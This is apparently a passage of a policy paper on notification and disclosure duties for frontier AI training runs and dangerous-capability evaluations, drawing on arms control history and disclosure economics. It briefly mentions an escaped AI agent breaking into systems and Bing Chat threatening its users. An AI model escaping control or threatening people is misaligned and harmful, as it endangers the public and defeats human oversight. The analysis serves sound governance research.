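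Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is strong on this point. In 1932 the British Admiralty feared inspections would reveal that stocks of some war materials had fallen to "a dangerously low level". In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the hidden programmes could learn how he was protected. Captured recordings show senior officials discussing that danger. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that without this danger there would have been no war in 2003. That is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what American leaders would have done with better evidence.

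The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the risk of inspections revealing secrets. Early in the 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In later talks it proposed continuous monitoring of a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing details of other types. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting military secrets.

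Declaring an activity reveals less than declaring a capability in the case of launches, but not in general. India and Pakistan exchange little more than the dates of a launch window. But Iran's enemies already knew that it could enrich uranium, so they would learn less from an admission of that capability than from the location of a new plant, which they could use to plan an air strike. States also sometimes want to advertise a capability, as North Korea did in 2005, because a rival that knows about a weapon may make concessions.

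A one-line notice that a large AI training run will begin in March reveals little, but a monitor checking it might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Daley adds that a rival can store harmless-looking data and analyse it years later with better AI. Charnock and colleagues note that companies also regard advance knowledge of a new pre-training run as commercially sensitive.

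A notice of a dangerous capability has a different drawback because it may lead a rival to speed up its own research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two competing laboratories, one of which finds solid evidence of a danger and can warn the public. If it does, defenders protect themselves, but the rival infers that the laboratory may be ahead.

Suppose this happens 100 times, and in 60 of those cases the laboratory has reached an advanced stage. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other laboratory is advanced. Being chased costs an advanced laboratory twice as much as a less advanced one. With one set of invented values for the remaining costs, Ding's formulas give these results:

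| Reporting rule | Warnings from advanced laboratories | Warnings from others | Times the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 15 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 22 or 23 |
| Voluntary, with the benefit of reporting a fifth higher | 18 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 32 |
| Compulsory and public | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 |

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. Rewarding them produces more warnings, but half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so an official reading only the published reports would not notice that the race had accelerated. Compulsory public reporting gives defenders all 100 warnings, but the rival now knows that 60% of them come from advanced laboratories and speeds up every time.

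Adding a confidential channel to the voluntary system makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. This is a reason to send capability notices to a regulator or a trusted body before publishing them. But governments would have to trust that body, and Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Ding's model is theoretical, and real warnings such as Anthropic's on Mythos came with test results that revealed progress directly. Ding argues that laboratories react to news of each other's progress, citing OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough. Those rumours were about mathematics, so the example doesn't show that a safety warning would have the same effect.

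### Preventing a misreading

Launch notices exist to stop other states from mistaking a test for an attack. Carnegie sees this danger growing as China develops an early-warning system that could let it fire before incoming missiles land, because China might mistake an American test for an attack. Giving notice a day ahead is an easy way to reduce that risk.

This reason barely applies to training runs, because nobody watching a data centre will mistake it for an incoming strike, and a run lasts for weeks or months. A closer AI equivalent is a foreign government mistaking an escaped agent's break-in for a deliberate attack. That risk is a reason for incident reports, and perhaps for advance notice of hacking tests that could reach the open internet.

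Notices of training runs could also spare governments a surprise. Daley thinks this bargain is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. If one of them believes the winner will gain a permanent advantage, it has little reason to announce its runs. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. A government that expected sabotage would fear that rivals could use its training notices to choose targets.

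### Research nobody can see and weapons everybody knew

The biological forms seem to contradict much of this, because states agreed to declare research that outsiders cannot see, whose purpose is easy to hide and which may be sensitive. But the commitment is only political, and many governments ignore it. Daley notes that later talks on verification failed amid disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The forms show that, when little depends on it, states will accept a duty to declare activities that outsiders cannot see. The Soviet Union's returns show that such a duty may achieve little.

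A more serious objection is that arms control had no need for achievement notices. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT and START, each already knew that the other could build intercontinental missiles. Each wanted to know how many the other had and how each new type performed. If so, the lack of achievement triggers in arms control is weak evidence about whether such triggers could work.

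States have sometimes regulated weapons before anyone relied on them, and those cases partly answer the objection. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, mention early bans on blinding lasers and on placing nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. The laser ban covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. The seabed and space bans depend on where a state puts a weapon. In each case, governments based the ban on a design purpose or an action rather than a level of performance.

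Arms control negotiators had good reason to be wary of technical definitions. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas released from projectiles. The ban technically did not cover Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, because the gas came from canisters. A capability threshold for AI would have to anticipate much faster technical change.

These arms control agreements were bans, so a state that reported reaching a banned capability would have been admitting a violation. A dangerous AI capability is usually legal to have, and it may surprise everyone, including its developer. Arms control has rarely required states to report a capability that was both permitted and unexpected, so its preference for activity-triggered duties is only weak evidence that an achievement-triggered duty would fail for AI.

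### One model and five notices

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the United States has agreed to send China five notices about it. Training starts on 1 March, and staff begin using an early version on 1 May.

| Date | Notice | What Beijing learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Planned training | The size of the run and when it will start | Whether the run will succeed, and what the model will be able to do |
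| 1 May | First internal use | The model is already useful to its developer | Which dangerous abilities it has |
| 1 June | Completed training | A finished model exists, which someone could copy or steal | The same |
| 10 June | Start of a hacking evaluation | The company is testing for this danger | Whether the test is routine or a response to something alarming |
| 5 July | Result of the evaluation | The model scored below the threshold | Whether better testers would have got a higher score |

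The company then spends the first half of September training the model further on hacking tasks and giving it better tools. This takes 10^24 FLOP, or 0.5% of the original total. By 15 September the model can break into well-protected systems.

The notice of planned training warned Beijing more than seven months ahead, but only that a large model was coming. The notice of completed training came too late for pausing the run to help. According to Daley, a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A notice that an evaluation has begun could even mislead, because a careful company that tests every model would send one as often as a worried company.

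The notice of internal use could be much more useful if it contained more than a date. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how a model scores on tests of AI research, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. This information would help Beijing judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. But Charnock and colleagues intended the disclosures for regulators, auditors and the public, and would give the sensitive details only to regulators and auditors, so a rival government would probably get only the public summary.

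The result is the only notice that directly concerns the dangerous ability, and it is out of date by 15 September. Beijing has received five true notices and may now be more confident than if it had received none. This problem is realistic because, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers and others often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

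Repeating the notices would help. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. If the count started on 1 May, the second 90-day report would be due on 28 October, six weeks after the model gained its new ability. The report would come sooner if the company treated September's tuning as a major update, but it could easily regard 0.5% more compute as minor. A better rule would require a new evaluation after any tuning aimed at a dangerous skill, however little compute it took.

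Someone other than the original developer may also tune the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring companies that modify a model to test the new version. The cost of testing could drive small companies out of the market, and limiting the duty to a few companies would miss some of the risk. If the model's weights are public, the person who modifies it may live in a third country and have no duty to notify the United States or China.

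### Reporting every result or only a crossing

A government could require developers to report the results of all their dangerous-capability evaluations, or to report only when a model crosses a threshold. The first duty, the AI counterpart of START I's telemetry exchange, has an activity trigger because it arises whenever a developer completes an evaluation.

Suppose a developer must notify the government only when a model reaches a 50% success rate on a test, and three successive versions score 20%, 35% and 48%. The government hears nothing, just as it would if the developer had not run the tests. If the developer had to report all its results, the government would see the trend and could prepare. Routine reports also take away the developer's choice about when to raise an alarm.

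However, they put more secrets at risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that companies worried about poorly secured recipients leaking their trade secrets and about damage to their reputations. A report might even be illegal, for example if a model had worked out classified information about nuclear weapons. A notice that a threshold has been crossed, with no further detail, contains much less to leak.

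Both duties also share a weakness, since a company that does not test has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this problem for ordinary products. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Testing is worth less to a company that must disclose both.

Suppose a product is equally likely to cause its buyer $2 or $6 of harm per unit, and only a test can show which. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay. In the straight-line demand version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company might earn 16 units of profit if buyers know the product is safer and 4 if they know it is more dangerous. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that doesn't test earns 9, because buyers assume average harm. Testing raises its average profit to 10, a gain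 of only 1.

If disclosure is voluntary instead and half the companies test, a silent company earns about 7.1, because buyers are suspicious of silence. A company that tests earns 16 if the result is good and 7.1 if it hides a bad one, for an average of about 11.6. Testing therefore gains it about 4.4. If the test costs 3, the company will run it only when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing the compulsory rule discourages.

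AI differs from this example in ways that could weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to test its models and disclose the results. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are not the developer's customers, so a good safety result may not bring in much extra revenue. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. But a result that alarms a regulator may attract buyers. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". A company may be much keener to show that its model finds software flaws than to show that it can help design a virus.

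A duty to report only threshold crossings most discourages developers from testing the models most likely to be dangerous. Suppose a reported crossing would cause a delay worth $50 million. A developer that sees a 2% chance of a crossing expects a test to cost it $1 million in delay, while one that sees a 40% chance expects a cost of $20 million. A duty to report all results would also place some of the burden on tests of safe models, but developers would still have a reason to avoid testing dangerous ones.

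Work on contract law provides a partial counterargument. Shavell showed in 1994 that compulsory disclosure gives the best possible outcome if buyer and seller know equally little before the seller investigates, according to Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). Bar-Gill and Porat found that this is not true when the seller knows more from the start. AI developers usually do know more from the start, because their engineers have watched the model train and tried it out before any formal test.

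Leaving disclosure voluntary also has a drawback, because companies may not explain their failures. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. They argue that regulators who wait for strong evidence before acting make that evidence harder to get, so the first rules should aim to produce it.

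### Making the tests compulsory

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it could require disclosure without discouraging testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to control testing this well. American rules, for instance, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the cables lasted.

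AI developers could comply just as narrowly by testing their models with poor prompts and few tools. To prevent this, a rule would have to set a minimum effort for eliciting a model's capabilities and let someone other than the developer check it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a company. Limiting what they publish may make companies more willing to admit them, but if the public learns only that an assessment took place, it cannot tell whether the company fixed any problems. Evaluators could partly address this by giving their full findings to a regulator and publishing a summary.

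The test dates would still need activity triggers, such as the end of a large training run, the first internal use, or tuning for a dangerous skill. Fixed test dates would also make the seven-day deadline in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act much harder to avoid.

Governments have more difficulty compelling tests in other countries. Washington cannot make a Chinese company test its models, and *The Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. The two governments could instead each require tests at home and tell the other only when a model crossed an agreed threshold. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, this would reveal the relevant fact without exposing the secrets around it. Daley calls this property filterability and says nobody yet knows whether monitors could achieve it for AI computing against a hostile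 state. The arrangement would also depend on each side believing that the other had tested properly, which no sensor can yet confirm.
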